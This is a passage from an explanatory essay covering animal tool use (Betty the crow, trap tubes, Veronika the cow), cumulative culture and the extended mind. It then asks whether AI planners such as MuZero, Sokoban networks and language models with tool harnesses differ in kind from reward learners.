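Conversely, many capable animals rarely use tools. Nearly all the gorillas in a survey of a dozen zoos used them, but researchers have seen wild gorillas do so only a few times. One explanation is that wild gorillas can usually tear food open. Rooks can make and use tools in captivity, but nobody has seen them use one to get food in the wild. Anatomy can also limit tool use, since a kea's curved beak cannot hold a stick straight. *Impacted Bones* (Hurwitz, Almeida‐Warren and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than one per cent of species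 are known to use tools, but this figure reflects what animals need and can hold as much as how clever they are.

Animals that inherit a tool-using habit can also learn new techniques. New Caledonian crows and the woodpecker finches of the Galápagos develop basic stick use even if no adult shows them how. But when researchers gave young finches an artificial tree trunk, five of them learned to lever food upwards, a technique that would be useless in the wild.

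Four features make tool use better evidence of intelligence:

- **Novelty.** An animal that solves a problem its ancestors never faced cannot be relying entirely on an inherited solution, though it may be adapting one.
- **Choice of the right tool.** New Caledonian crows will replace a stick that proves too short, as *New Caledonian crows attend to multiple functional properties of complex tools* reports. Trial and error could explain this. It would be more impressive if a crow looked at a deep hole and chose the long stick first.
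- **Manufacture.** Making a tool can require foresight, but a fixed routine can also produce one. Manufacture counts for more when the animal changes the design to suit the job.
- **Transfer to a changed problem.** If a habit and an understanding of the problem would lead to different actions, an experimenter can see which one the animal relies on.

### Betty's wire

In 2002, Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik put a small bucket of food at the bottom of a vertical tube and gave two captive New Caledonian crows a hooked wire and a straight one. When the male flew off with the hook, the female, Betty, bent the straight wire into a hook and lifted out the bucket. In later trials with only straight wire, she did this nine times out of ten.

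Researchers already knew that wild crows of this species cut hooks from forked twigs, but nobody had reported them bending their tools. Betty seemed to have invented a technique for a material not found in the forest, and her hook became a textbook example of animal intelligence.

Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016), in *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows*, offered a simpler explanation for Betty's wire bending. She had lived in the wild when young and may have been following a routine that was normal for her species. They had watched 18 wild-caught crows make 85 hooked tools from plant stems. Ten of the crows deliberately bent the shaft, usually by trapping it under a foot and pulling with the bill. One wedged its stick upright in a hole and pulled it sideways, as Betty had done with the wire. The stems are springy, so a crow has to bend them hard to leave a slight curve. The same action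 would put a sharp bend in soft wire.

Colbourne and Auersperg reply that Betty would still have been innovative, because she applied the routine to a new material and for a new purpose. Wild crows curve the shaft of a tool that already has a hook, whereas Betty used the bend as the hook. In a later study she learned to straighten aluminium strips that were too curved, although this took her several trials.

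An easy and useful control would have been to give Betty a task that needed only a straight wire and see whether she bent it anyway. She had used sticks and bamboo skewers in other experiments without any reported attempt to bend them, but these materials barely bend, so those experiments are not a good substitute.

Children are surprisingly bad at this problem. *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?* reports that they failed it up to the age of five, and most did not succeed until they were eight. Betty may have inherited a tendency to bend her tools, which would have made the right action far more likely to occur to her, so her success doesn't mean that she understood hooks better than a five-year-old does.

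Rutz and colleagues think rooks provide a more convincing case. Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery reported in 2009 that captive rooks also bent wire into hooks, and wild rooks are not known to use tools to get food. Even this result needs checking, because nobody knows whether rooks bend material when they build nests.

### The trap tube

Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli designed a test to distinguish animals that understand a problem from those that have only learned a rule. In 1994, they gave four capuchin monkeys a clear horizontal tube with food inside and a trap in the middle of its floor. The monkeys had to push the food out with a stick. If the food was to the left of the trap, they had to insert the stick from the right, because pushing from the left would move the food into the trap.

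Three of the monkeys kept losing food about half the time. The fourth learned to succeed on most trials. Visalberghi and Limongelli then turned the tube upside down, so the trap was on top and could not catch anything. Either end would now have worked, but the fourth monkey kept putting the stick into the end farther from the food. She seemed to have learned a rule about where to put the stick without learning that food falls through holes.

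However, a monkey that understood the trap perfectly might do the same, because the old rule still worked and took almost no extra effort. In 2005, Francisco Silva, Dana Page and Kathleen Silva found that human adults also tended to avoid an inverted trap. The reversal shows that the monkey had a rule, but not that she lacked any understanding.

A better test changes the task so that the rule an animal has already learned no longer works. Amanda Seed and colleagues ran such a test with rooks in 2006, using tubes with two traps, only one of which would catch the food. Seven of eight rooks learned to avoid that trap. The researchers then gave them two rearranged versions without the familiar trap, so the birds had to work out again which way was safe. One rook, Guillem, passed both. The other six had probably learned what to avoid by its appearance.

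Using a stick can make a problem harder. Colbourne and colleagues discuss two studies in which great apes moved food past traps with either their fingers or a stick. Among apes new to this kind of task, only a few of those using a stick learned to avoid the traps, while more of those using their fingers did. An ape with a stick has to watch the stick, the food and the trap together, and cannot feel the surface. An animal may therefore fail a tool test even though it understands the problem, so the trap tube alone does not show that capuchins know nothing about holes.

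### The cow with a brush

In January 2026, Antonio Osuna-Mascaró and Alice Auersperg reported that a cow could use one object as two different tools. The cow, Veronika, is a 13-year-old Swiss Brown who lives as a pet in an Austrian village. Scientific American's *A tool-using cow is challenging what we know about farm animal intelligence* says she began by scratching herself with fallen branches. Her owner noticed this more than ten years ago and later gave her sticks and rakes.

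The researchers repeatedly put a deck brush on the ground in front of Veronika, a cow, with the bristles pointing left or right at random. According to Vetmeduni's *Flexible use of a multi-purpose tool by a cow*, she picked it up with her tongue and usually used the bristles on firm areas such as her back, which she scrubbed with broad sweeps. She switched to the handle for the softer skin of her udder and belly, and moved it gently. Smithsonian magazine's *A Cow Named Veronika Can Scratch Her Back With a Broom* gives the number of trials as 70, while Nautilus' *The “Far Side” Had It All Wrong* (2026) gives it as ten.

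The random placement matters because a cow that simply grabbed the nearer end would not show this pattern. In Science Media Centre Spain's *It is demonstrated for the first time that a cow can use tools* (2026), the psychologist Miquel Llorente takes the pattern as evidence of a clear intention. Veronika does well on choice. Before her, researchers had convincingly documented the use of a tool's two ends for different purposes only in humans and chimpanzees.

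But reward learning could explain her choices. Stiff bristles probably hurt her udder at once, and the handle feels better. She had years to learn this, and if that is how she chooses, she is a skilled Skinnerian creature. Scratching may also be easier than using a tool on something else, because she can feel the result immediately. Researchers could test whether she predicts how a tool will feel by showing her a new one with a rough end and a smooth end. If she chose the right end for each part of her body before either end had touched her, past scratching with that tool could not explain it, though she might still be generalising from other brushes.

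Christian Nawroth, who studies farm animals, notes that a single cow can show that a skill is possible but not how common it is. Most cows have neither the time nor the objects to develop such a skill, so its rarity is weak evidence that other cows couldn't learn it.

### How a tool passes on earlier trials

Tools much simpler than Gregory's scissors can also pass on their designers' work. A young chimpanzee that picks up a discarded termite probe can start with a suitable length and thickness that somebody else had to discover.

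A chimpanzee fishes for termites by putting a stick into the mound, waiting for termites to bite it, then pulling it out and eating them. The stick lets the chimpanzee get food from holes too narrow for its fingers and makes it less likely to be bitten. The chimpanzee doesn't need to know why termites attack sticks. In the Goualougo Triangle, in the Republic of the Congo, chimpanzees also fray the end of the probe into a brush, which gives the termites more to bite.

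Chimpanzee communities differ in how they use tools. Colbourne and Auersperg cite estimates of 42 types of tool use across the species, but only 6 to 22 in any one community. Local traditions could explain this, though differences in habitat probably matter too. Claudio Tennie, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello have argued that an individual chimpanzee could invent most of these techniques. Watching others may make a chimpanzee more likely to invent a technique without teaching it anything it could not have found alone. Nut cracking may be an exception, because chimpanzees rarely invent it and seem to need a lot of social learning to acquire it.

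Cumulative culture is the build-up of improvements over generations until people have techniques that none of them could have invented alone. Suppose a good canoe requires ten separate choices, such as the shape of the hull and the type of wood, and each builder has time to improve only one. A builder who starts from nothing gets one choice right, but if each builder copies the last canoe and improves one more feature, the tenth can get all ten right. If each choice has two options, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible designs, and nobody has had to try most of them. The example assumes that builders can judge each feature separately, which is often untrue of real canoes.

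This also explains why copying can do more for people than it did for Rogers's snerdwumps. The snerdwumps had only two behaviours, so a copier could never acquire a better one than an individual learner could find. Accumulation requires improvements that take longer than one lifetime to discover. Dennett thought that human plans draw on information that no individual has ever fully understood.

### Copying or technical reasoning?

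Researchers disagree about how much people need to understand a technology to improve it. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich argue that people can improve a tool over generations by copying successful versions and keeping lucky changes, even if nobody knows why the changes help.

In a 2019 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, participants tried to make a wheel roll faster down a track by moving four weights along its spokes. Each had five attempts, then passed on the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next person in a chain of five. The wheels became faster along the chain. But when shown pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster, later participants showed no better understanding than earlier ones.

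François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud argue that technical reasoning, the ability to work out how objects will affect one another, is central to cumulative culture. In 2021, Osiurak and colleagues partly repeated the wheel experiment and found that understanding improved along with speed. This undermines the earlier claim that understanding does not improve, but it does not show that better understanding made the wheels faster. People may have learned how the wheel works from seeing better wheels.

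The wheel was also unusually easy to improve without understanding it, because every participant could see its exact speed and had few parts to adjust. It is harder to tell whether a change to a bow helped, because the archer's skill and the wind also affect the shot. In a 2021 study, Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood found that Hadza bow makers in Tanzania understood some of the mechanics of their bows but not others. A tradition can evidently preserve a good design that its makers only partly understand. Reasoning would still help them avoid useless changes and repair a bow when the usual wood is unavailable, so the two explanations are compatible.

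### Tools for thinking

Some tools, such as sticks, help their users move things, while others, such as tallies, help them know things. A shepherd who cuts a notch for every sheep that leaves the fold can check in the evening whether any are missing without remembering how many there were. Unlike a stick, tallies, maps and written words represent something else, so they can be wrong.

The usual definitions of tool use fit objects like maps poorly, because reading a map may change only what the reader knows. Robert St. Amant and Thomas Horton proposed a definition that includes objects that carry information between the user and the environment. *Tool mastering today* accepts some non-mechanical tools but warns that a definition covering every computing device would be too broad to be useful.

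Number words are a good example of a thinking tool because some languages lack them. In 2008, Michael Frank and colleagues tested speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language with no words for exact numbers. The speakers could match a row of spools with the same number of balloons, but they were less accurate when the experimenter hid the spools and they had to remember the quantity. They could evidently grasp exact matching without number words, but the words would have helped them remember exact quantities.

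A person with a map can compare two roads they have never travelled and reject one without leaving home. The map serves the same purpose as an internal model, but it is outside the head. Unlike a chimpanzee's stick, it also contains what other people learned on their journeys.

### Can a notebook be part of the mind?

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that some of these tools are literally part of the user's mind. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players can turn a shape on the screen in about 0.3 seconds, including the button press, but need about a second to turn it in their heads, so they often turn it on the screen to find out whether it fits. Clark and Chalmers thought that if we would count a process as thinking when it happened in the head, we should also count it when it happens outside.

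Clark and Chalmers imagined two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook. He looks up the address and goes too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. They argue that we should say the same of Otto, because the information in his notebook explains his action just as her memory explains hers.

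Not every useful object qualifies as part of a person's mind. Otto always has his notebook with him, can easily look things up in it, trusts it automatically, and has consciously accepted what he wrote there. An encyclopedia in a distant library would not meet most of these conditions.

The main objection, from Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, is that the argument confuses what a mind depends on with what it consists of. A walker, for example, depends on the ground, but the ground is not part of the walker. They add that the marks in Otto's notebook have meaning only because people have agreed on how to read them, whereas brain states have meaning in their own right.

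Clark and Chalmers can answer that they rely on what the notebook does for Otto, not just on his connection to it. But the notebook's role isn't quite the same as memory's. If Inga hears that the museum has moved to Brooklyn, she may immediately realise that she needs a different train, but Otto can correct the address and still find the old train written on another page. Whether this difference matters depends on how closely something must resemble human memory to count as memory. Both sides can agree on everything Otto can do with and without his notebook, so we can't find out where his mind ends by testing his performance.

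## Do machines that plan differ in kind from machines that learn by reward?

Researchers have to infer from a crow's choices whether it planned, but with a machine they often know, because somebody wrote the planning procedure. When nobody did, they can stop the program and inspect the numbers inside it. Machines are therefore useful for finding out whether a creature that is Popperian in the strict sense differs in kind from a Skinnerian one, or only does the same job better.

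### Three tests for a difference in kind

A difference in kind is one that would not result from having more of the same capacity. Philosophers disagree about how to recognise such a difference, but three tests cover most of what people seem to mean by the term.

A machine passes the algorithm test if it chooses actions by a different procedure from a reward learner. A planner passes because it works out what its possible actions would lead to, whereas a reward learner looks up stored values. This test is the easiest to apply but also the weakest, because different procedures can do the same job. Two programs may sort a list of names in different ways, for example, and nobody would say that they differ in kind.

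A machine passes the resource test if it does things that the simpler system could not match with feasible resources. Resources matter because, in a world with a limited number of situations, a large enough table of habits, listing the best action for each situation, could match a planner. Such a table can be very large. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, an open room of 8 by 8 squares with four boxes allows about 38 million arrangements of the boxes and the player. Every new layout of walls would need a new table.

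A machine passes the learning test if it can learn from experience that would be useless to the simpler system. In the rat's maze, for example, only a rat that could combine two separately learned facts gained anything from the swapped doors.

### Robots with a simulator inside

Winfield and Blackmore (2022), in *Experiments in artificial culture*, described small robots that run a simulation of themselves, a design that Dennett's tower helped to inspire. The robot chooses what to do in a loop:

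1. It tracks the objects and other robots around it and sets up a simulated copy of the scene. The simulation includes a model of the robot and an exact copy of the program that controls it.
2. It generates about 30 actions that it could take next.
3. It runs each action in the simulation, 10 seconds into the future.
4. An evaluator judges the outcomes, for example by whether the robot would hit something.
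5. The results influence what the robot does, and half a second later the loop starts again.

Each loop covers 30 × 10 = 300 simulated seconds in half a second, so the simulation has to run about 600 times faster than real time. Winfield and Blackmore, like Godfrey-Smith, concluded that an internal model has no value unless something evaluates the consequences it predicts.

In one experiment, two of these robots had to pass each other. Four times out of five they passed smoothly, usually because one of them anticipated a collision and turned first. The rest of the time, both turned the same way at once and blocked each other, as people sometimes do in corridors, before getting past.

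Winfield and Blackmore put these robots on the Darwinian and Popperian floors of the tower but not on the Skinnerian one. The robots clear their memory at the end of each loop and learn nothing. Their engineers could skip a floor because they programmed the abilities directly, which Winfield and Blackmore admitted is a serious break with Dennett's framework. (They called the robots Darwinian because engineers had selected the design from many alternatives, which stretches the word.)

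The robots clearly pass the algorithm test and fail the learning test. The cost test is harder to judge. A reward learner could probably learn good habits for getting past one other robot, but only after many collisions, and it might need more whenever the arena changed.

An earlier group, the Copybots, imitated one another's movements. Their copying was imperfect, and one robot turned a triangular dance into a figure of eight, which the pair then kept copying. Winfield and Blackmore did not count the Copybots as Gregorian, because a Copybot cannot predict what a copied movement will do, but they did count their proposed Storybots. One Storybot would say "If I turned left, I would collide with the wall", and another would run the sentence in its own simulation and so learn of the danger without making the turn.

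In his 2007 blog post, Winfield imagined a further level. He called the creatures at this level Walterian, after W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist who built pioneering mobile robots. A Walterian creature would be artificial and could download any skill that another had learned. It could also simulate the evolution of its own body at high speed and then rebuild itself to match, as if someone who fell into a river could grow gills before drowning. Downloading is very fast copying, so on its own it looks like a difference of degree. Redesigning the body is a better candidate for a difference in kind, because it could let the creature learn skills that its old body ruled out.

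### A program that learns its own model

Winfield's robots got their simulator from their engineers. MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, had to learn one. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three learned functions:

s⁰ = h(observations)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The function h turns what the program has seen into a hidden state, s, which is just a set of numbers. From a hidden state and an imagined action, a, the function g predicts the immediate reward, r, and the next hidden state. The function f then estimates the future reward from that state, v, and gives probabilities, p, for the moves worth considering there. To choose a move, MuZero does the following:

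1. It uses h to encode the present position.
2. It follows a line of imagined moves, favouring those that f recommends, those that have looked good so far and those it has seldom tried.
3. When the line reaches a position it has not yet considered, it uses g and f to predict what happens there and how good it is.
4. It passes that estimate back along the line and adjusts the value of every move on it.
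5. It repeats this 800 times in a board game, or 50 times in an Atari video game, and then makes a real move. The more often the search visited a move, the more likely MuZero is to choose it.

Suppose one move earns 1 point and leads to a state worth 2, while another earns nothing and leads to a state worth 5. Without discounting, the moves are worth 3 and 5, so MuZero chooses the second.

To train the program, its designers replay stretches of stored games and run the model five steps ahead using the moves actually played. They adjust all three functions together so that the predicted rewards match the real ones, the values match the eventual results, and the recommended moves match those the search found best. The search therefore also trains the program's quick judgments.

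MuZero's model only has to predict reward, value and moves correctly. Its hidden state doesn't have to resemble a Go board or contain enough information to redraw one. The model is therefore closer to Dennett's handbook for pilots than to Craik's tide predictor.

MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that knew the rules, at Go, chess and shogi. In Go it kept improving with search times of up to 10 seconds a move, although its searches in training took about a tenth of a second. Extra search helped much less in Atari games, where the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. Even with a single simulation, which amounts to acting without looking ahead, MuZero did well. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that it had absorbed the benefits of search during training.

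A similar network trained on the game Ms. Pac-Man by Q-learning, with no search, learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score. MuZero thus passes the algorithm test, and does well on the cost test in Go. The Ms. Pac-Man result also suggests that planning can make learning easier, but the comparison covers only two methods on one game.

### World models after MuZero

Training a model to predict only reward, value and good moves does little to make it keep details that don't affect the score, so much of the model might be useless if the goal changed. Several later systems learn more about the world itself. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, practises in sequences that its model generates and then acts without looking ahead, much like a Dyna agent. It learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples.

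Meta's V-JEPA 2, also from 2025, does look ahead when it acts. It learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. To move an object, it predicts where different arm movements would lead and picks those that should end closest to a picture of the goal. It passes the learning test more convincingly than MuZero does, since a pure reward learner would learn nothing from video in which it neither acts nor receives a reward.

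Some world models are meant more for practice than for planning while acting. In February 2026, the self-driving car company Waymo announced a simulator built on Genie 3, a DeepMind model that generates scenes a user can move through. The simulator can create events that a car would rarely encounter, such as a tornado. The car benefits from this practice even if it never runs the simulator while driving.

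### Planning that nobody built in

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks to play Sokoban by reward alone, with no explicit model or search procedure. Sokoban players who don't think ahead can get stuck, because boxes can be pushed but not pulled, and a box in a corner can't be moved out. Their main network passed information through three layers three times before each move and kept a memory between moves.

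After a billion training steps, the network built by Guez and colleagues solved 99 per cent of new levels of ordinary difficulty, compared with 84 per cent for a rival design built around forward simulation. The researchers then looked for behaviour they would expect from a planner. The network had trained with four boxes but lost only 3.5 per cent of its performance with seven. It also solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels when they made it wait at the start, which gave it time to compute, whereas a simpler network did not improve with waiting.

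A traditional search could still do better on the hardest levels. A larger version of the network solved 80 per cent of them in under 48 minutes, while a search program guided by a small network solved 94 per cent in 10 hours.

Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour, and asked whether a definition should exclude a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly. A sceptic could answer that rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. To find out, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside such a network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They counted a network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and was influenced by them when it acted.

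Researchers could read from the network's activity whether the player would later step on each square of the board and which way it would push a box from there. Together, these predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and improved if the network had longer to compute.

The network might have been representing a decision without using the representation to make it, a problem researchers also face with replay in rats. Bush and colleagues could test this by editing the plan. They built levels with a short and a long route and altered the network's activity to favour the long one. The network then took the long route on 90 to 99 per cent of trials when they edited the player's path, and on 56 to 81 per cent when they edited a box's path, depending on the layer. Random changes of similar size worked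 about a third of the time at best. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which a bad route appears and is then replaced by a better one.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found part of the mechanism. Some units store the direction in which a box will move from each square. The connections between them extend a route one square at a time, as a push would move the box, so they contain part of a model of the game. At a wall, the activity turns negative and spreads back along the route, which removes the last few steps and lets another route emerge. By strengthening these connections, the researchers got a network trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 board.

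Calling this network "model-free" is thus misleading, because the term describes how it learned rather than what it learned to do. An earlier study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), found that the benefit from extra thinking appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. This complicates Lind's complaint about the credit that animals and machines get for associative learning, because an animal could plan even if it had learned to do so through reward.

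The Sokoban network passes the algorithm test, although its plans also resemble stored values in some respects. Its result on the cost test depends on how long the networks train. After 20 million steps it solved 80 per cent of levels, compared with 25 per cent for a more ordinary network, but after a billion steps the scores were 99 and 92 per cent. On the learning test, it can handle extra boxes, but a better experiment would make one target worthless and check, without further training, whether the network stopped pushing boxes there.

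Other designs look more like planners than they are. *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence* (Briegel and De las Cuevas, 2013) proposed an agent that stores short clips of its experience. When the agent perceives something, one clip activates another at random, with some links more likely than others, until a clip triggers an action. Reward strengthens the links that led to success, and the agent can also combine old clips into events that never happened. But in the simplest version, a clip of a perception leads directly to a clip of an action, so the agent acts almost from habit, even though it replays a memory first.

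### Chess without search

Today's strongest chess engines combine search with quick learned estimates of how good a position is. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to do without the search. "Amortized" means that the planning is done in advance, during training. They used the engine Stockfish 16 to evaluate the legal moves in positions from 10 million games, then trained a network to predict the resulting evaluations, about 15 billion in all. To play, the network estimates the value of each legal move and picks the best. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans.

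The network learned from a planner, much as Rogers's copiers rely on what others have found out, so the result doesn't show that planning is unnecessary in chess. Training the network still required search, because Stockfish had to analyse all those positions first. Even then, it remained weaker than Stockfish.

Changing the rules would separate the two more clearly. If knights moved differently, an engineer could correct the rule in Stockfish, and its search would follow the new moves immediately, even if some of its estimates were now poor. The network would need a new set of evaluations to learn from. It therefore fails the learning test, but it matches its teacher closely enough to make the cost test seem less decisive.

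Its design does not settle whether it passes the algorithm test. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network inside another chess engine, Leela Chess Zero, with the engine's search switched off. They found that in some positions the network represented good moves from later in the game, and that these representations affected its next move. A network without a search procedure may therefore still look ahead to some extent.

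### Does competence require a world model?

Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that, under certain conditions, an agent good enough at reaching goals that take many steps must contain a model of its world. To prove this, they offer the agent choices and use its decisions to work out what it has learned.

Suppose a lever gives food 70 per cent of the time. An agent has learned to use the lever well, but an observer doesn't know the probability. The observer lets the agent choose between two goals for 100 presses, either getting food at most k times or getting it more than k times. The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen. A good agent will choose "more than k" when k is 50 and "at most k" when k is 90, and it will switch somewhere near 70. The observer can therefore recover the probability by varying k and noting where the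 agent switches, without seeing the lever.

The theorem limits how far such an estimate can be from the true probability, P:

error ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals, and δ is the largest fraction by which the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would reach a goal 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must reach it at least 72 per cent of the time. For the lever, with no shortfall, the error is at most about 0.065 when n is 101 and 0.0065 when n is 10,001.

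The proof assumes that the world has a finite number of situations, its rules stay fixed, and the agent can see which situation it is in and can eventually reach any situation from any other. The limit on how far the agent falls short must hold for every goal in the family, including odd ones such as getting food at most 40 times. An agent that is good only at immediate goals may have no model.

In experiments, Richens and colleagues found that their method still worked when an agent broke the last condition. Their agents failed completely at some goals, but the method recovered the environment's rules with a low average error as long as the agents did well on average at long goals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out another restriction, that somebody has to give the agent an explicit goal. It extends this line of work to agents that see only their own history and so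 must hold any information about the world in memory.

The theorem shows that the agent contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to predict anything. An immense table listing the best first action for every goal would also satisfy the theorem, since the observer could work out the lever's probability from the table. The result therefore bears more on the cost test than on the algorithm test. A table covering every long goal would soon become too large to build, so a real agent with that much competence probably represents the world more compactly. The theorem reveals little about a network like the one that plays chess without search, because that network has learned only one goal.

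### Do language models plan?

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time, so it could produce a whole poem without planning beyond the next word. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans further ahead. They gave it the first line of a poem, ending in "grab it", and examined its activity before it began the second. Representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and the model wrote a line that ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit", and when they inserted "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green".

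As in Sokoban, the editing is important because it shows that the upcoming word influences the words before it. But choosing a rhyme in advance is a modest kind of planning, and nobody has shown that the model compared complete lines before choosing one. Taufeeque and colleagues also object that explanations of this kind hold only for the particular prompt studied, whereas theirs describes how the Sokoban network handles any input.

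A network can also predict very well from a poor model of the world. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict the paths of planets, much as a language model learns to predict text. Its predictions were accurate. To test what it had learned, they then gave it a little data on a new task, predicting the forces on the planets. If it had picked up Newton's laws, the forces it predicted should have tended to depend on mass and distance as Newton described, but they fitted a nonsensical law instead.

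This is compatible with the theorem, because predicting orbits is a single task and the theorem requires success at many goals. The orbit result also shows why good predictions are weak evidence for a world model. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi routes in Manhattan. It gave nearly perfect directions until they closed 1 per cent of the streets, when its accuracy fell to 67 per cent. A model of the street map would have let it find a detour.

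Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can plan more visibly. They can write down a step, reject it if it leads nowhere, and try another. Bush and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason mainly through reward, came to correct itself this way, so its planning may also have grown out of reward learning. The written steps serve as working memory, rather like Otto's notebook.

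Researchers often test such models on Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about stacking blocks in a given order. In 2024 Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary puzzles. When they replaced the names of the actions and objects with misleading ones but kept the logic the same, it solved 52.8 per cent. Changing the names would not affect a program that searches through the moves, so the model was evidently relying partly on familiar wording.

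That weakness has shrunk. In late 2025 Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp reported that GPT-5 solved about as many planning problems as LAMA, a planning program, when the problems were worded normally. Disguised wording still lowered its score, but by less than researchers had found with earlier models. Newer models have since replaced both o1-preview and GPT-5, so these results are better evidence of improvement than of a limit on what such models can do.

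Language models do well on one version of the learning test. If a user tells a model that the doors in a maze have been swapped, the model can use that fact in its next answer without any reward. But a model that can use a new fact in a short puzzle may still fail to work out all the consequences of one in a long puzzle.

| System | Different algorithm? | Beyond a simpler system at feasible cost? | Can it learn what a simpler system could not? |
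|---|---|---|---|
| Winfield's robots | Yes | Unclear | No, they do not learn |
| MuZero | Yes | Yes in Go, less clearly in Atari | Partly, because search improves its training |
| V-JEPA 2 | Yes | Unclear | Yes, from video without rewards |
| Sokoban network | Yes, though nobody designed it | Yes early in training, less so later | Copes with extra boxes, but not shown for new goals |
| Chess network without search | Not by design | No, but it needed a planner's evaluations | No |
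| Language models | To some extent | Depends on the task and the model | Yes, from facts in a prompt, with uneven results |

The last column comes closest to a difference in kind. More memory lets a table hold more habits, and more examples let a network copy a search engine more closely. Neither helps when a creature learns a fact that has not yet affected any reward, which is when planning helps most.

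### Does a machine have goals of its own?

Johannes Jaeger, a researcher at the University of Vienna, thinks the important difference is between living things and algorithms. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), he argued that no existing AI system is an agent, however well it plans. In his view, general intelligence includes the ability to set one's own goals, which living things can do because they make themselves. A cell's enzymes help to produce the cell's other parts, including more enzymes, and those parts maintain the conditions the enzymes need. The cell's basic goal is to keep this process going, and nobody gave it that goal. An algorithm's goals, by contrast, are "always imposed from outside", even when the programmer states them as vaguely as "complete this text".

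He added that a living thing cannot be separated into hardware and software as a computer can, and that it lives in a "large world" where problems are ambiguous and information is scarce. An algorithm's world contains only what its designers and data have already defined. He therefore wanted to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry".

Even if Jaeger is right, his distinction does not separate planners from reward learners. He counts a bacterium swimming towards food as an agent, so a Darwinian creature would be on one side, with MuZero and the simplest Q-learner on the other. His argument is about whose purposes a system serves, whereas Dennett's tower is about how a system finds good actions.

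One reply is that animals did not choose their basic goals either. Natural selection gave rats their liking for food, much as a programmer gives MuZero points for winning. Jaeger can answer that selection is not an agent with purposes, and that a rat keeps itself alive by pursuing its goals while MuZero gains nothing by winning. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that MuZero's planning is fake. Planning seems more like addition, where a simulation gives a real sum, than like a storm, where a simulation leaves nothing wet. A robot that avoids a wall after simulating the collision has really avoided the wall. Self-manufacture seems more like the storm, so Jaeger's distinction between doing something and imitating it is much more convincing there.

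Trained systems also cast some doubt on the idea that designers define everything in advance. MuZero's designers did not specify what its hidden states should represent. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values guiding its plans differ from the reward used in training. The reward included a penalty for every step, but the network's plans don't represent the length of a route. It tends to take short routes only because these are the first to connect a box with a target. The designers therefore did not choose what the network would use to guide its actions, although they chose its reward. The network was still far from setting its own goals, since it went on pushing boxes onto targets as they intended.

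## Do language models that use tools and propose hypotheses reach the top stages?

A language model learns from text written by millions of people, so it seems to start near the top of Dennett's tower, at a level our ancestors reached late. Newer models can also run programs, work out the rules of unfamiliar games and write proofs for open problems in mathematics. Whether this makes them Gregorian creatures, or even scientists, depends on what their tools contribute and who checks the results.

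### How a language model uses a tool

A language model produces only text, so it cannot run even a calculator by itself. Another program, often called a harness, passes text to the model and acts on what comes back. Suppose somebody asks a model to multiply 48,317 by 9,206:

1. The harness gives the model the question and a written description of each tool, such as a calculator that accepts sums.
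2. The model writes a call, which is a short piece of text in a fixed format. It names the calculator and the sum.
3. The harness recognises the call, pauses the model and runs the calculator.
4. The harness adds the result, 444,806,302, to the text that the model has to work from.
5. The model continues from this longer text, and either answers the question or writes another call.

Engineers can replace the calculator with a search engine or a robot arm. If a call fails, the error message also comes back as text, and the model can correct its mistake. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before they call a tool or reply. ChatGPT keeps this reasoning in the conversation record, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains, and replaces the record with a summary if it gets too long.

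The loop can occur on more than one floor of the tower, because its five steps are the same whatever the tool does. If the tool is a chess engine, the model can find out what a move would lead to before anyone plays it. If the tool deletes files, the call is a trial in the real world, and a mistake may be permanent.

### Using, choosing and making tools

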